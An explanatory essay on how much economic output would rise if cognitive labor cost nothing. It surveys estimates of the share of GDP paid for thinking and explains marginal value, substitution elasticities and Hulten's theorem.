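# How Much Economic Output Free Cognitive Labor Could Unlock

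## What free cognitive labor means and how output is counted

Cognitive labor is paid work that produces information, judgments or decisions rather than physically handling things. An accountant closing a set of books does cognitive labor, as does a nurse deciding whether a patient needs a doctor, while a roofer laying tiles does mostly physical work. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more cognitive labor, economists have tried to estimate how much more an economy would produce if such labor cost nothing. Their estimates range from under 1 percent to more than tenfold, partly because they expect different things of AI and partly because they make different assumptions about the other inputs to production.

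Such estimates rest on a thought experiment in which the price of thinking falls to zero, so anyone can have as much analysis, design, planning and advice as they can use. People must still do the physical work, and machines, land and energy stay as scarce as before. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a milder version, in which many cognitive services cost very little to supply while physical resources, land, energy and human time remain limited.

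This thought experiment differs from two similar ones. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham asks what would happen if computers could do every task a human can, including physical tasks through robots. Physical labor would then no longer be scarce, and the gain in output would be far larger. *Consequences of automating remote work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers only work that people can do entirely from home with a computer. That excludes a plumber working out on site why a boiler has failed, which is cognitive work but not remote. Like Cunningham's essay, this exercise concerns the quantity of work and not its quality, so free cognitive labor here means an unlimited supply of the kind of thinking people already sell.

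### Why real AI is cheap and not free

AI agents are programs that carry out work in many steps with little supervision. *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) disputes the common argument that the price of cognitive labor must fall to zero because agents cost almost nothing to copy. Zhu argues that agents turn computing equipment into cognitive work, so the supply of that work depends on chip factories, power, water and land, which can't be copied.

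Zhu derives a ceiling on wages from this. If a person and an agent are interchangeable on a task that people are still employed to do, the hourly wage for it cannot exceed λ × k × r, where r is the rent of one chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours needed for an hour of agent work, and λ is the number of agent hours that match one human hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, and an hour of agent work takes one chip-hour and matches an hour of human work, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Zhu's illustrative range for the strongest models, at 2024–2025 prices, is $1 to $10. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) similarly finds that in the long run wages tend toward the cost of the computing that could do the same work.

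A firm that now pays $60 an hour for design work would save 97 percent if the price fell to $2, so calling the work free introduces little error. The simplification is less accurate for a whole economy, because a vast expansion of computing would compete with other production for power, land and construction crews. The zero price is best read as a limiting case, because cognitive labor that uses scarce resources adds less to output than the same labor would if it used none.

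### The accounts of one small firm

Imagine a workshop that builds and installs wooden staircases. It owns its building, and taxes are left aside.

| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---:|
| Sales | 1,500,000 |
| Timber, varnish, electricity and other purchases from outside | 500,000 |
| Value added (sales minus purchases) | 1,000,000 |
| Part of value added paid for thinking: design, pricing, scheduling | 300,000 |
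| Part paid for handling: cutting, carrying, fitting | 300,000 |
| Part left for the owner of the equipment: saws, van, building | 400,000 |

Value added is what the workshop contributes beyond the goods and services it buys from others and uses up. Subtracting the timber avoids counting it twice, since it is already included in the sawmill's output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, adds up value added across all industries to get gross domestic product (GDP). BEA's *Income approach* reaches the same total by adding employee pay, taxes on production less subsidies, the surplus left to businesses, and an allowance for worn-out equipment. Economists can therefore use what an economy pays for thinking to draw conclusions about output.

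GDP mostly excludes the thinking people do for themselves, such as planning a holiday or helping a child with algebra. It can also miss paid activity. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the statistics miss most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

The labor share is the fraction of GDP paid to workers. In the workshop it is 60 percent, since thinking and handling together earn $600,000 of the $1,000,000. That figure follows *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. The cognitive share is the fraction paid to people for thinking. In the workshop it is 30 percent, but this number is invented, and the real one takes some work to establish.

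Official figures for the labor share differ because statisticians define it differently. Axios reported a record low in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York trace such headlines to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series that stood at 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and covers only about three-quarters of the economy. They find that employee pay across the whole economy was 50.4 percent of gross domestic income and 68.3 percent of net income, which excludes depreciation and taxes on production and corporate profits. The earnings of the self-employed also make the share harder to measure, since they mix pay for work with a return on the owner's investment. The conventional 60 percent falls between these figures. An estimate that scales with the labor share shrinks by a sixth if the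 share is 50 percent instead of 60. Gross domestic income was about $32.2 trillion a year, so one percentage point equals roughly $322 billion a year.

A job usually consists of several tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract or measuring a stairwell. Even a manual job involves some thinking. A carpenter who fits stairs also reads the drawing and decides what to do about a crooked wall. Dividing jobs into tasks lets economists treat the decision and the fitting separately.

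Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. If the same staff with the same saws turn out 5 percent more staircases because someone found a better way to lay out the boards, TFP has risen by 5 percent. If output rises because the owner bought another saw, the part of the increase due to the extra saw does not count toward TFP. The BLS handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines TFP growth as output growth, minus the growth of labor times its share of income, minus the growth of capital times its share. For US private business in 2025, BLS reported output growth of 2.6 percent, growth in combined inputs of 1.7 percent and, after rounding, TFP growth of 0.8 percent.

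These comparisons all use real output, which is adjusted for changes in the general price level. If staircases become cheaper and the workshop sells the same number, its revenue falls but its real output stays the same.

### What a wage measures

The workshop buys 5,000 hours of thinking a year, all at $60 an hour. The first few hours are worth far more than that, because the whole business depends on them. Without measurements and a drawing, no staircase will fit. Later hours go into improving the design, and the last ones into tidying the paperwork. The owner keeps buying hours until one more would add only about $60 to the value of output.

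The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more hour of work. The BLS calculates TFP by assuming that firms pay each input the value of its marginal product, which is roughly true where many buyers and sellers compete. Under that assumption, a wage measures the value of one more hour of work, not the total value of all the hours worked.

Adam Smith described the same puzzle in *The Wealth of Nations*. Tsang's *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond "Paradox"* reproduces the passage. Nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists in the 1870s resolved the puzzle by separating a good's total value from its marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. People would give up nearly everything for their first liter of water, but where water is plentiful,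 one more liter is worth little, and the price depends on the value of that extra liter. Diamonds are scarce enough that one more still sells for a high price.

People tend to ask how much the workshop would lose without any thinking and how much it would gain from unlimited thinking, but the $300,000 wage bill measures neither. Without any thinking, the workshop would lose much more than $300,000, probably its entire output. If thinking were unlimited, hour 5,001 would add slightly less than $60, later hours would add less still, and at some point another revision of the drawing would add nothing. We can therefore infer very little about the value of much more thinking from the fact that thinking is indispensable. The gain depends on how fast the value of extra hours falls, which depends on what else the workshop can combine them with.

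### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily firms shift toward an input that has become relatively cheaper. Suppose thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to handling. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more thinking for each hour of handling, and thinking's share of their spending falls. If σ is 2, they use about 20 percent more, and its share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

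When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, because each is of limited use without more of the other and the scarce one limits output. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Farming once made up most of the economy in many countries. Machines made food abundant, but people did not replace housing and transport with ever more food, and agriculture is now 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. In the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered looms made British cloth cheap, and buyers took so much more of it that the textile industry's share of the economy grew and the effect on total output was correspondingly large.

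In the workshop, better drawings can save some handling by cutting waste and avoiding return visits, but someone still has to carry the staircase up to the third floor. Most production is similar in that better planning can replace some of the physical work but not all of it, so the disagreement is over which effect dominates across an economy. Korinek and colleagues set σ between tasks at 0.5. Epoch AI treats 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound and considers a case with σ at 10 more likely, citing how well output held up when offices emptied in 2020. It concedes that output may instead have held up because much office work had never really needed an office.

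This σ measures how easily thinking can substitute for the other things production needs, not how easily AI can substitute for a human thinker. Software might review contracts as well as a paralegal, making it a near-perfect substitute for one, but contract review would still be a poor substitute for pouring concrete.

### Levels and growth rates

A change in the level of output makes the economy larger than it would have been, while a change in the growth rate makes it grow faster each year, so the gap keeps widening as long as the change lasts. Forecasts about AI often switch from one to the other. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, because 1.047 to the 15th power is about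 2. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent a year.

Part of any such rise would have happened anyway. US income per person has grown roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), and 15 years at that pace makes people about 35 percent richer. A country that doubles its income in 15 years is about 49 percent richer than it would have been at that pace.

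A one-time gain in output can also be expressed as a temporary rise in growth. Suppose free cognitive labor raised output by 30 percent, once, over 15 years. Growth would run at about 3.8 percent a year instead of 2, then return to 2, and people would stay 30 percent richer than on the old path. Free cognitive labor produces a one-time gain of this kind unless it also speeds up the discovery of new technology.

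### Output, income and power

The accounts above bear directly only on how much richer the economy becomes. How much of that gain the supplier of cognitive labor keeps and how much power the supplier gains over others are two separate questions.

Income can fall even as output rises. If thinking costs the staircase workshop nothing, it costs rival workshops nothing either, and competition pushes down the price of stairs. Customers gain, and so may the fitters, whose hours now limit the number of staircases. The supplier of thinking earns nothing from it because its price is zero. If a supplier can produce thinking at no cost but charges for it, the buyers no longer have free thinking. Jones (2025) notes in *AI and Economic Growth* that, as computers spread, the share of US GDP paid to them fell from about 3 to 2 percent over 25 years, because prices fell faster than quantities rose. In a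 May 2026 talk, Jones argued that the high returns go to weak links, the tasks that production cannot do without and that stay scarce.

Power over others, which includes the ability to coerce, deceive or disable, is even further from what the national accounts measure, because none of it has to involve a sale. Korinek and colleagues explicitly leave catastrophic risks and political economy out of their model. Jones suggests that weak links may delay the benefits of AI, because every essential task has to improve before output can soar, but bring the dangers forward, because damaging a single link can be enough. For example, a bad actor could use an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Cunningham treats politics and warfare separately from the economy but thinks political structures largely follow economic ones. If so, a very large rise in output would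 also rearrange power. A small rise would offer much less reassurance, since an attack on a payments network can do great harm without adding anything to GDP.

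## How much of GDP is paid for thinking

National accounts have no separate line for thinking, as the staircase workshop's accounts did. Statisticians record pay by industry and occupation, and nearly every one of these mixes thinking with handling, so researchers have had to decide where to draw the boundary. Their figures for the United States range from under a tenth of GDP to almost two-thirds. Much of that spread exists because the researchers set out to count different things, and only a few of the figures come close to measuring the cognitive share.

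Researchers also report these figures in different units, as a share of workers, of pay, or of total output. Multiplying a share of pay by the labor share, the fraction of GDP that goes to workers, gives a share of GDP. If half of all pay goes to thinking and the labor share is 60 percent, pay for thinking is 30 percent of GDP.

### Industries that produce knowledge

In 1962 the economist Fritz Machlup published *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*. Earlier statisticians had measured spending on scientific research, but Machlup used a much broader definition of knowledge that covered anything anybody knows (Godin 2008, *The Knowledge Economy*). He counted passing knowledge on as well as discovering it, so his total included schoolteachers, newspapers and typewriter factories.

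That total was $136.4 billion in 1958. Education made up 44 percent of it, and media such as newspapers, telephones and television made up 28 percent. Information services such as legal advice and stockbroking accounted for 13 percent, research and development for 8 percent, and information machines for 6.5 percent.

Machlup compared the total with an adjusted version of gross national product (GNP), a measure closely related to GDP. Official statistics at the time counted business research as a cost of making other things and left out the wages that students give up by staying in school. Machlup regarded both as output, so he added them to GNP and to the knowledge total. Knowledge production was then almost 29 percent of adjusted GNP. Without the students' lost wages, which came to $20.7 billion, the share would have been about 25 percent. Machlup thought the exact ratio mattered little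 and expected that dropping questionable items or adding missing ones would barely change it.

The 29 percent includes money that doesn't pay for thinking and misses some that does. It counts the wages of press operators, the cost of paper and the profits of television stations. Notebooks' *Fritz Machlup, the "Knowledge Industry," and Alvin Toffler* (1996) calls the definition "extremely generous" because it covers stationery, typewriters and advertising. But the figure hardly includes the salary of a bookkeeper at a steel mill, because the mill sells steel and the salary is part of the steel industry's costs.

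Porat (1977) closed much of this gap in *The Information Economy*, a study for the US Department of Commerce. He counted the firms that sell information goods and services, then added the information work that other organizations do for their own use, such as a steel mill's bookkeeping. Information accounted for 46 percent of GNP in 1967 and 53 percent of labor income, according to Godin. Apte and Nath (2007), in *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy*, updated the GNP figure to about 56 percent for 1992 and 63 percent for 1997. Business services, medical services and education grew fastest. Jonscher, in *Information Technology and the United States Economy*, wrote that such studies generally find that information makes up half of all economic activity, though the exact number depends on the definition.

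Apte and Nath's figure of 63 percent is too high to be the cognitive share of GDP, because all workers together, including roofers and cooks, receive only about 60 percent. A good part of what they counted must be income from buildings, equipment and other capital in the information business. An economy would not save that money if thinking became free, because banks would still need branches and telephone companies would still need cables.

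Pay is a better guide, and both early counts have a pay-based version. NTIA's *United States Trade in the Merchandise of Information Industries*, a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, puts the pay of Machlup's knowledge-producing occupations at 32.4 percent of all employee compensation. Porat's figure for 1967 was 53 percent of labor income. With today's conventional labor share of 60 percent, these would come to 19 and 32 percent of GDP. Most of the gap between the two counts probably exists because Porat counted a wider range of jobs, since a rise of 20 points in the nine years from 1958 to 1967 is too fast to be growth alone.

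### People in cognitive occupations

One way to estimate how much of GDP is paid for thinking is to count workers by occupation. Korinek and colleagues classify twelve of the 22 major groups in the official US classification of occupations as cognitive. These cover management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, social services, law, education, the arts and media, health professions, sales, and office work. The other ten include construction, repair, factory production, transport, cleaning, food preparation, personal care, and policing. In a 2025 government household survey, 62.4 percent of workers belonged to the cognitive groups. Multiplying that by labor's 60 percent share of GDP gives about 37 percent of GDP, or roughly $12 trillion a year.

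That calculation treats a share of workers as if it were a share of pay. It would be exact if everyone earned the same, as Korinek and colleagues assume for the starting point of their model, but people in cognitive occupations earn more on average. If six out of ten workers do cognitive work at $50 an hour and the other four earn $30, the six make up 60 percent of the workforce but earn $300 of the $420 in total hourly pay, or 71 percent.

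If cognitive workers are a fraction h of the workforce and earn w times as much as everyone else, their share of total pay is hw / (hw + 1 − h). With h at 62.4 percent and an assumed w of 1.5, they receive about 71 percent of pay, or 43 percent of GDP.

In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, MIT researchers Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate how people divide their working time among tasks, which provides data for estimating how much of GDP is paid for thinking. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in about 900 occupations and, for many tasks, records how often workers say they perform them. Bouquet and Sheffi converted these answers into times per year, counting a daily task 260 times and an hourly one 2,080 times, then divided each task's number by the total for the occupation. For example, farm labor contractors perform about 1,960 tasks a year,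 counting repetitions, and about 471 of these are supervising crews, so supervision makes up 24 percent of the job.

Bouquet and Sheffi used these percentages to divide each occupation's hours and pay among its tasks. A language model classified each task as cognitive or manual, then by whether it was routine and whether it centered on dealing with other people. The three cognitive categories account for 71 percent of hours and 80 percent of pay. If labor receives 60 percent of GDP, pay for cognitive tasks equals 48 percent of GDP.

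The same numbers imply that an hour of cognitive work earns about 1.6 times as much as an hour of manual work. With that ratio in the formula above, the 62 percent of workers whom Korinek and colleagues count in cognitive occupations receive about 73 percent of pay, which raises their share of GDP from 37 to about 44 percent. So the 37 percent is probably several points too low, assuming that everything people do in cognitive occupations is thinking.

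The MIT figure also has problems. After Bouquet and Sheffi dropped occupations with poor data, their sample covered 65 percent of hours and 61 percent of pay in the economy. The missing occupations pay better than average, so leaving them out doesn't obviously inflate the cognitive share. O*NET also doesn't record how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi treat each occurrence as equally long. A report that takes three days to write counts no more than a phone call. To check how much this matters, they gave non-routine tasks twice the weight, and the original shares still accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. At five times the weight, the original shares accounted for 56 percent.

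The researchers also cannot observe what an employer pays for each task, so they spread an occupation's pay over its tasks in proportion to how often people do them. This method puts the same price on a nurse's hour of lifting patients as on an hour of deciding which patient needs a doctor. If hospitals pay nurses mainly for their judgment, the true share of pay for thinking is higher than the estimate.

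### Work that people can do from home

During the pandemic in 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman asked how many jobs people could do entirely from home. According to Epoch AI, they used surveys of working conditions in nearly 1,000 O*NET occupations. They ruled out an occupation if, for instance, its workers on average used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most of them worked outdoors every day.

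Dingel and Neiman found that 37 percent of US jobs passed, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages, so weighting by pay again makes a difference. Those wages equal about 28 percent of GDP. The occupational count also gave 37 percent, but as a share of GDP rather than of jobs, so the match is a coincidence.

This method has the advantage of a fairly clear test. If someone can do a whole job through a computer and an internet connection, very little of it is physical handling, so most of it must be thinking or communicating the results of thinking. But a great deal of thinking also happens on site, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a failed boiler. The remote share therefore works better as a lower bound on the cognitive share than as an estimate of it.

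This method also classifies each job as a whole. To avoid that, Epoch AI asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to label every task in O*NET as remote or not, then checked a small random sample by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were labeled remote, which is close to the share of jobs that Dingel and Neiman classified as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18 percent, so far fewer whole jobs qualified than in Dingel and Neiman's study.

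Epoch AI explains that the two exercises had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman asked what people could do from home in an emergency. In 2020, people accepted remote versions of services they would normally have wanted in person, such as doctor's appointments. Epoch AI asked which tasks a computer program might soon take over, and applied a stricter standard.

The task count also shows that remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were scattered at random, the top five tasks would all be remote in only about one occupation in 200, but this is true of one in eight. Most of the other occupations mix remote tasks with ones that have to be done in person.

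Epoch AI uses the 34 percent as the share of work that is remote, and bases its estimates of a doubling or more of output on it. That share of work would account for about 20 percent of GDP if remote tasks earned the same as other tasks. Remote jobs pay more than average in Dingel and Neiman's data, so 20 percent is probably an underestimate for remote work, and a larger one for all thinking.

### Tasks that AI could do or speed up

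Most economists who estimate the effect of AI on output start instead from exposure, a rating of whether AI could do a task or speed it up, even if no one uses it that way yet. The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. The paper rates O*NET tasks on more than one scale, and economists have drawn quite different totals from its ratings.

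One of the scales rates tasks on five levels by how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 percent in ten years, used it to conclude that 20 percent of the economy's labor tasks are exposed. Arnon used the same scale in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* and estimated that 40 percent of labor income is exposed. The study comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that projects the effects of economic policy.

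The difference comes from how each of them converted the levels into numbers. Eloundou and co-authors had scored the levels at even intervals from 0 to 1 to make them easier to compare with other measures. Arnon explains that Acemoglu read these scores as the percentage of a task that AI could do, so a score of 0.5 seemed to mean exactly half. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he excluded every task with that score. But the original definition of that level covered tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent.

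| How much of the task AI could do | Score of Eloundou and co-authors | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's main weight | Arnon's broader weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than half | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Resulting exposed share** | **38%** | **20%** | **40%** | **48%** |

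If AI could do 70 percent of the work of preparing a sales forecast, Arnon would count 0.7 of that task as exposed, and Acemoglu would count none of it. Working backward from the four totals suggests that tasks at this level account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between 20 and 40 percent. The rest comes from tasks that AI could do almost entirely, which Arnon weights at 0.95 and Acemoglu at 0.75.

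Arnon's reading is closer to what the raters meant. It also does not depend heavily on the choice of weights, since using the original scores directly gives 38 percent. Acemoglu's number still works as a narrower measure of the tasks AI could do with very little human help, but it does not show that AI could be used for only a fifth of work.

Arnon describes the 40 percent as a share of both GDP and labor income. This follows Acemoglu, who assumes that exposed tasks make up the same fraction of both and accounts for labor's share of their cost later in the calculation. Pay for exposed tasks is a smaller share of GDP. At a labor share of 60 percent, it is 24 percent of GDP by Arnon's count and 12 percent by Acemoglu's.

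Exposure also differs greatly among the occupations that Korinek and colleagues class as cognitive. In Arnon's data, AI could do about 76 percent of the work in office and administrative jobs, 68 percent in business and finance, 30 percent in teaching and library jobs, and 23 percent for doctors, nurses and other health professionals. In construction, by comparison, exposure is 9 percent. Exposure generally rises with an occupation's pay until about the 80th or 90th percentile, where AI could do around half of the work, and then drops sharply for the best-paid occupations, including business executives and medical specialists.

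Eloundou and co-authors also rated tasks by time saved. A task has direct exposure if a chat system alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It has software exposure if saving that much time would require other software built on a language model, such as a program that can search a firm's own records. Bouquet and Sheffi applied this scale to their task data and found the following division of US work.

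| Rating | Share of labor input | Share of pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| A chat system alone could halve the time | 15% | 15% |
| Software built on a language model could halve the time | 42% | 51% |
| Neither could halve the time | 43% | 34% |

About two-thirds of the labor in the row for chat systems is routine cognitive work, such as filling in standard forms. The row for software consists mainly of analysis, judgment and dealing with people. These tasks pay better, so the row's share of pay is much larger than its share of labor. A firm that gives its staff only a chat window would reach a small part of the work it could speed up by connecting a model to its own systems.

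The two exposed rows add up to 66 percent of pay, compared with Arnon's 40 percent. The ratings come from the same researchers, but the scales measure different things. If AI could halve the time a task takes and a person still had to do the rest, the whole task would count as exposed on the time scale, while Arnon would count at most part of it.

Nearly all of the exposed work in Bouquet and Sheffi's data is cognitive, but some cognitive work is unexposed. This unexposed cognitive work accounts for about 15 percent of all pay, or 9 percent of GDP, and about half of it involves managing, persuading or otherwise dealing with people. The thought experiment of free cognitive labor includes this work too, whereas a calculation that uses an exposure share applies only to a particular generation of AI. These ratings date from 2023, and raters looking at today's AI agents would probably mark more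 tasks as exposed.

Actual use is lower still. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from Massenkoff and McCrory's (2026) measure of which tasks people do with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Tasks with significant use at work made up 14 percent of working time, with use that only assisted a person counted at half weight. The average was 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in others. Korinek and colleagues call this measure conservative because the data are from late 2025 and tasks with little use count as zero.

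### What blurs every count

Many jobs combine thinking and physical work so closely that any division is partly arbitrary. Korinek and colleagues put surgeons in the cognitive group, along with cashiers, whom the official classification counts as sales workers. They put head cooks and supervisors of building crews in the other group. These errors partly offset each other. If people in cognitive occupations spent 15 percent of their time on physical work, and everyone else spent 20 percent of theirs on thinking, thinking would take up 61 percent of working time, close to the original 62. But the offset depends on those two invented percentages. If the other group spent 40 percent of its time on thinking, the total would be 68 percent.

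Dividing jobs into tasks does not fully separate thinking from physical work, because a single task can involve both. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Godin discusses as an influence on Machlup's broad idea of knowledge, argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. In Ryle's view, a skilled person does not first work out a theory and then put it into practice. When a carpenter feels that a joint is about to split and eases off the pressure, there may be no separate piece of thinking that someone else could supply.

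Free advice could save an employer the pay for the hour a carpenter spends on drawings, and perhaps for most of the time spent deciding what to do about a crooked wall. It could not replace judgment that exists only in how the carpenter's hands move. The part of pay that free thinking could replace is therefore smaller than the part that rewards knowledge or skill.

Past thinking is another difficulty, because the national accounts record much of the income from it as a return on capital. Suppose the staircase workshop pays a programmer $20,000 for a program that works out how to cut boards with less waste. The $20,000 is pay for thinking in the year the programmer earns it. In later years the program saves timber, and the savings go to the owner, like the return on a saw. US national accounts now treat spending on software and research as investment, which is how Machlup wanted to treat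 research in 1962. Research alone was about 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the figures Korinek and colleagues use.

If thinking became free, much of that capital income would be at risk too. A rival could have an equally good cutting program written for free, and the first workshop's program would lose most of its value. A patent would keep more of its value, because the law stops competitors from using the invention even if they could have thought of it themselves for free. Even so, the cognitive share understates how much of GDP depends on thinking being expensive.

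Machines have also taken over some of the thinking that people were once paid to do. In 1958 banks needed so much labor to process checks that Machlup called it a massive data-processing operation, though there were no figures on what it cost. Computers now do most of that work, and what banks pay for it goes largely to the owners and makers of equipment and software, so counts based on today's wages leave it out. This omission is appropriate for estimating what would happen if the remaining thinking became free, but it makes comparisons over long periods hard to interpret.

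Nearly all the modern figures omit unpaid thinking. Machlup included students' time and the teaching that parents do at home, and had to enlarge GNP to include them. Korinek and colleagues leave out what households do for themselves, as GDP does. Including unpaid thinking would raise the share. If it were worth an extra 10 percent of GDP, a cognitive share of 37 percent would become 47 out of 110, or 43 percent. Free help with taxes would make a household better off but would not raise GDP, and might lower it if the household had been paying an accountant. For estimates of GDP, it is consistent to leave unpaid thinking out of both the share and the total.

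The best starting point for estimating the value of free cognitive labor is what people in cognitive work earn. Counting workers puts this at 37 percent of GDP, and weighting them by pay puts it between 44 and 48 percent. The difference between 37 and 48 percent is about $3.4 trillion a year. Some of the higher figure pays for physical handling within cognitive jobs, or for judgment that nobody could supply from outside, so 37 percent is a reasonable, if cautious, working estimate. The remote and exposure shares measure narrower categories of work and should not be used in its place.

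The last column below shows pay as a share of GDP, assuming labor receives 60 percent of GDP. Where researchers give only a share of workers or tasks, that figure stands in for the share of pay.

| Source | What counts | Share reported | Pay as share of GDP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Machlup, 1958 | Output of knowledge industries, including equipment and students' time | 29% of adjusted GNP | not measured |
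| Porat, 1967 | Information work in all organizations | 46% of GNP; 53% of labor income | 32% |
| Apte and Nath, 1997 | Update of Porat's count | 63% of GNP | not measured |
| Korinek and colleagues | People in management, professional, sales and office jobs | 62.4% of workers | 37% |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Cognitive tasks in all jobs | 80% of pay | 48% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 46% of wages | 28% |
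| Epoch AI | Tasks that people can do remotely | 34% of tasks | 20% |
| Acemoglu | Tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent | 20% of labor tasks | 12% |
| Arnon | Tasks of which AI could do at least half | 40% of labor income | 24% |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Tasks that a chat system alone could do in half the time | 15% of pay | 9% |
| Bouquet and Sheffi | Tasks that need software built on a language model to halve the time | 51% of pay | 31% |

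## Hulten's theorem: from savings on a task to gains in output

If about 37 percent of GDP pays for thinking, making it cheaper should raise output, but the share alone does not show by how much. Most economists estimate the gain with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in an efficient economy, the percentage rise in total output equals the percentage saving on a task times that task's share of GDP. If a task worth 5 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent cheaper, output rises by about 0.5 percent. In the United States, such a task would cost roughly $1.6 trillion a year, and the saving would be about $160 billion.

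An accountant would do the same multiplication to work out how much money the change saves. It is less obvious that the result also gives the gain in output, because workers switch jobs and prices change once a task becomes cheaper.

### Deriving the theorem

Let y be the amount of a task that people do in a year and p its price. Total output is the sum over all tasks:

Y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + p₃y₃ + …

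The first task's share of output is s₁ = p₁y₁ / Y. Now suppose a better method lets the same workers do more of this task, by a fraction a. If nobody changes jobs and prices stay where they were, y₁ grows by a × y₁, which adds p₁ × a × y₁ to output. Dividing by Y gives the theorem:

ΔY / Y = s₁ × a

With a share of 0.05 and an improvement of 0.10, output grows by 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

This calculation leaves out the workers who change jobs. Before the improvement, an hour of work added about the same amount to output everywhere, say $60, because employers who could get more from an hour would have hired workers away from those who got less. After the improvement, an hour spent on the first task adds up to $66. Moving an hour to that task therefore adds at most $6, since the hour was already producing $60 elsewhere. The gain per hour and the number of hours that move are both roughly proportional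 to a, so the total gain is roughly proportional to a², which economists call a second-order effect. When a is 0.10, a² is 0.01. The same reasoning applies if the price of the task falls so far that workers leave it.

The effect of the change in price is also second-order. The first extra unit of the task is worth the old price, and the last is worth a little less. Valuing the extra units at the old price therefore overstates their worth by an average amount per unit proportional to a. The number of extra units is also proportional to a, so the total error is proportional to a².

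These effects matter little here. If workers can move freely and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is between 0 and 2, an exact calculation shows that making the 5 percent task 10 percent cheaper raises output by 0.50 to 0.56 percent.

### Domar weights

In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, Hulten (1978) tried to measure past productivity growth, not forecast the effects of a technology. This was difficult because industries buy from one another. A more efficient sawmill produces more timber, which lets other firms produce more as well.

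In 1961, the economist Evsey Domar proposed weighting each industry's productivity growth by the ratio of its sales to the economy's total final output. These ratios are now called Domar weights. Hulten proved that the weighted sum equals the rate at which the economy's capacity to produce grows when labor and capital stay the same.

Suppose an economy consists only of the staircase workshop, with sales of $1,500,000, and a sawmill that sells it $500,000 of timber and buys nothing. GDP is $1,500,000, because the workshop's sales already include the value of the timber. The workshop's Domar weight is 1 and the sawmill's is one-third, so the weights add to more than 1. If both firms become 3 percent more productive, output rises by about 4 percent. The workshop's improvement contributes 3 percentage points, and the extra timber contributes 1.

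The weight for a task that people do inside a firm is what the firm pays for the task, divided by GDP. The workshop pays $300,000 for thinking, so a 10 percent saving is worth $30,000. Treating the saving as a 2 percent improvement in the whole workshop and weighting that by the workshop's sales gives the same $30,000. The weight for all cognitive labor is therefore the cognitive share.

### Why the theorem is useful

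To apply the theorem, an economist needs to know only how much people spend on a task and how much cheaper it will become. For a small change in an efficient economy, the effect on total output does not depend on whether the product has good substitutes, how complex its supply chains are, or how quickly workers can change jobs, which David Baqaee's essay in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021) describes as surprising. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of about 3 percent of US GDP, so making either 1 percent more productive raises output by about 0.03 percent.

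To a first approximation, AI also raises TFP by the same amount whether it replaces workers or assists them, as long as the savings are the same (Korinek and colleagues). Suppose reviewing a contract costs $100. A paralegal using AI might do it for $70, or a program might do the whole job for $70. Either way, the economy saves $30 per contract. The effect on workers is very different, because the paralegal loses the entire $100 if the program does the whole job.

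Forecasts about AI usually start from the theorem because it is simple. Acemoglu (2025) used it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to reach his low estimate.

### When the conditions fail

The theorem requires that prices reflect costs and that workers and equipment are where they add the most value, but neither is quite true. Suppose the staircase workshop has few competitors and keeps its prices high by building fewer staircases than it could. It might pay $60 for an hour of thinking that adds $75 to the value of output. If thinking becomes 10 percent more productive, each hour adds another $7.50, but an estimate based on wages would include only $6.

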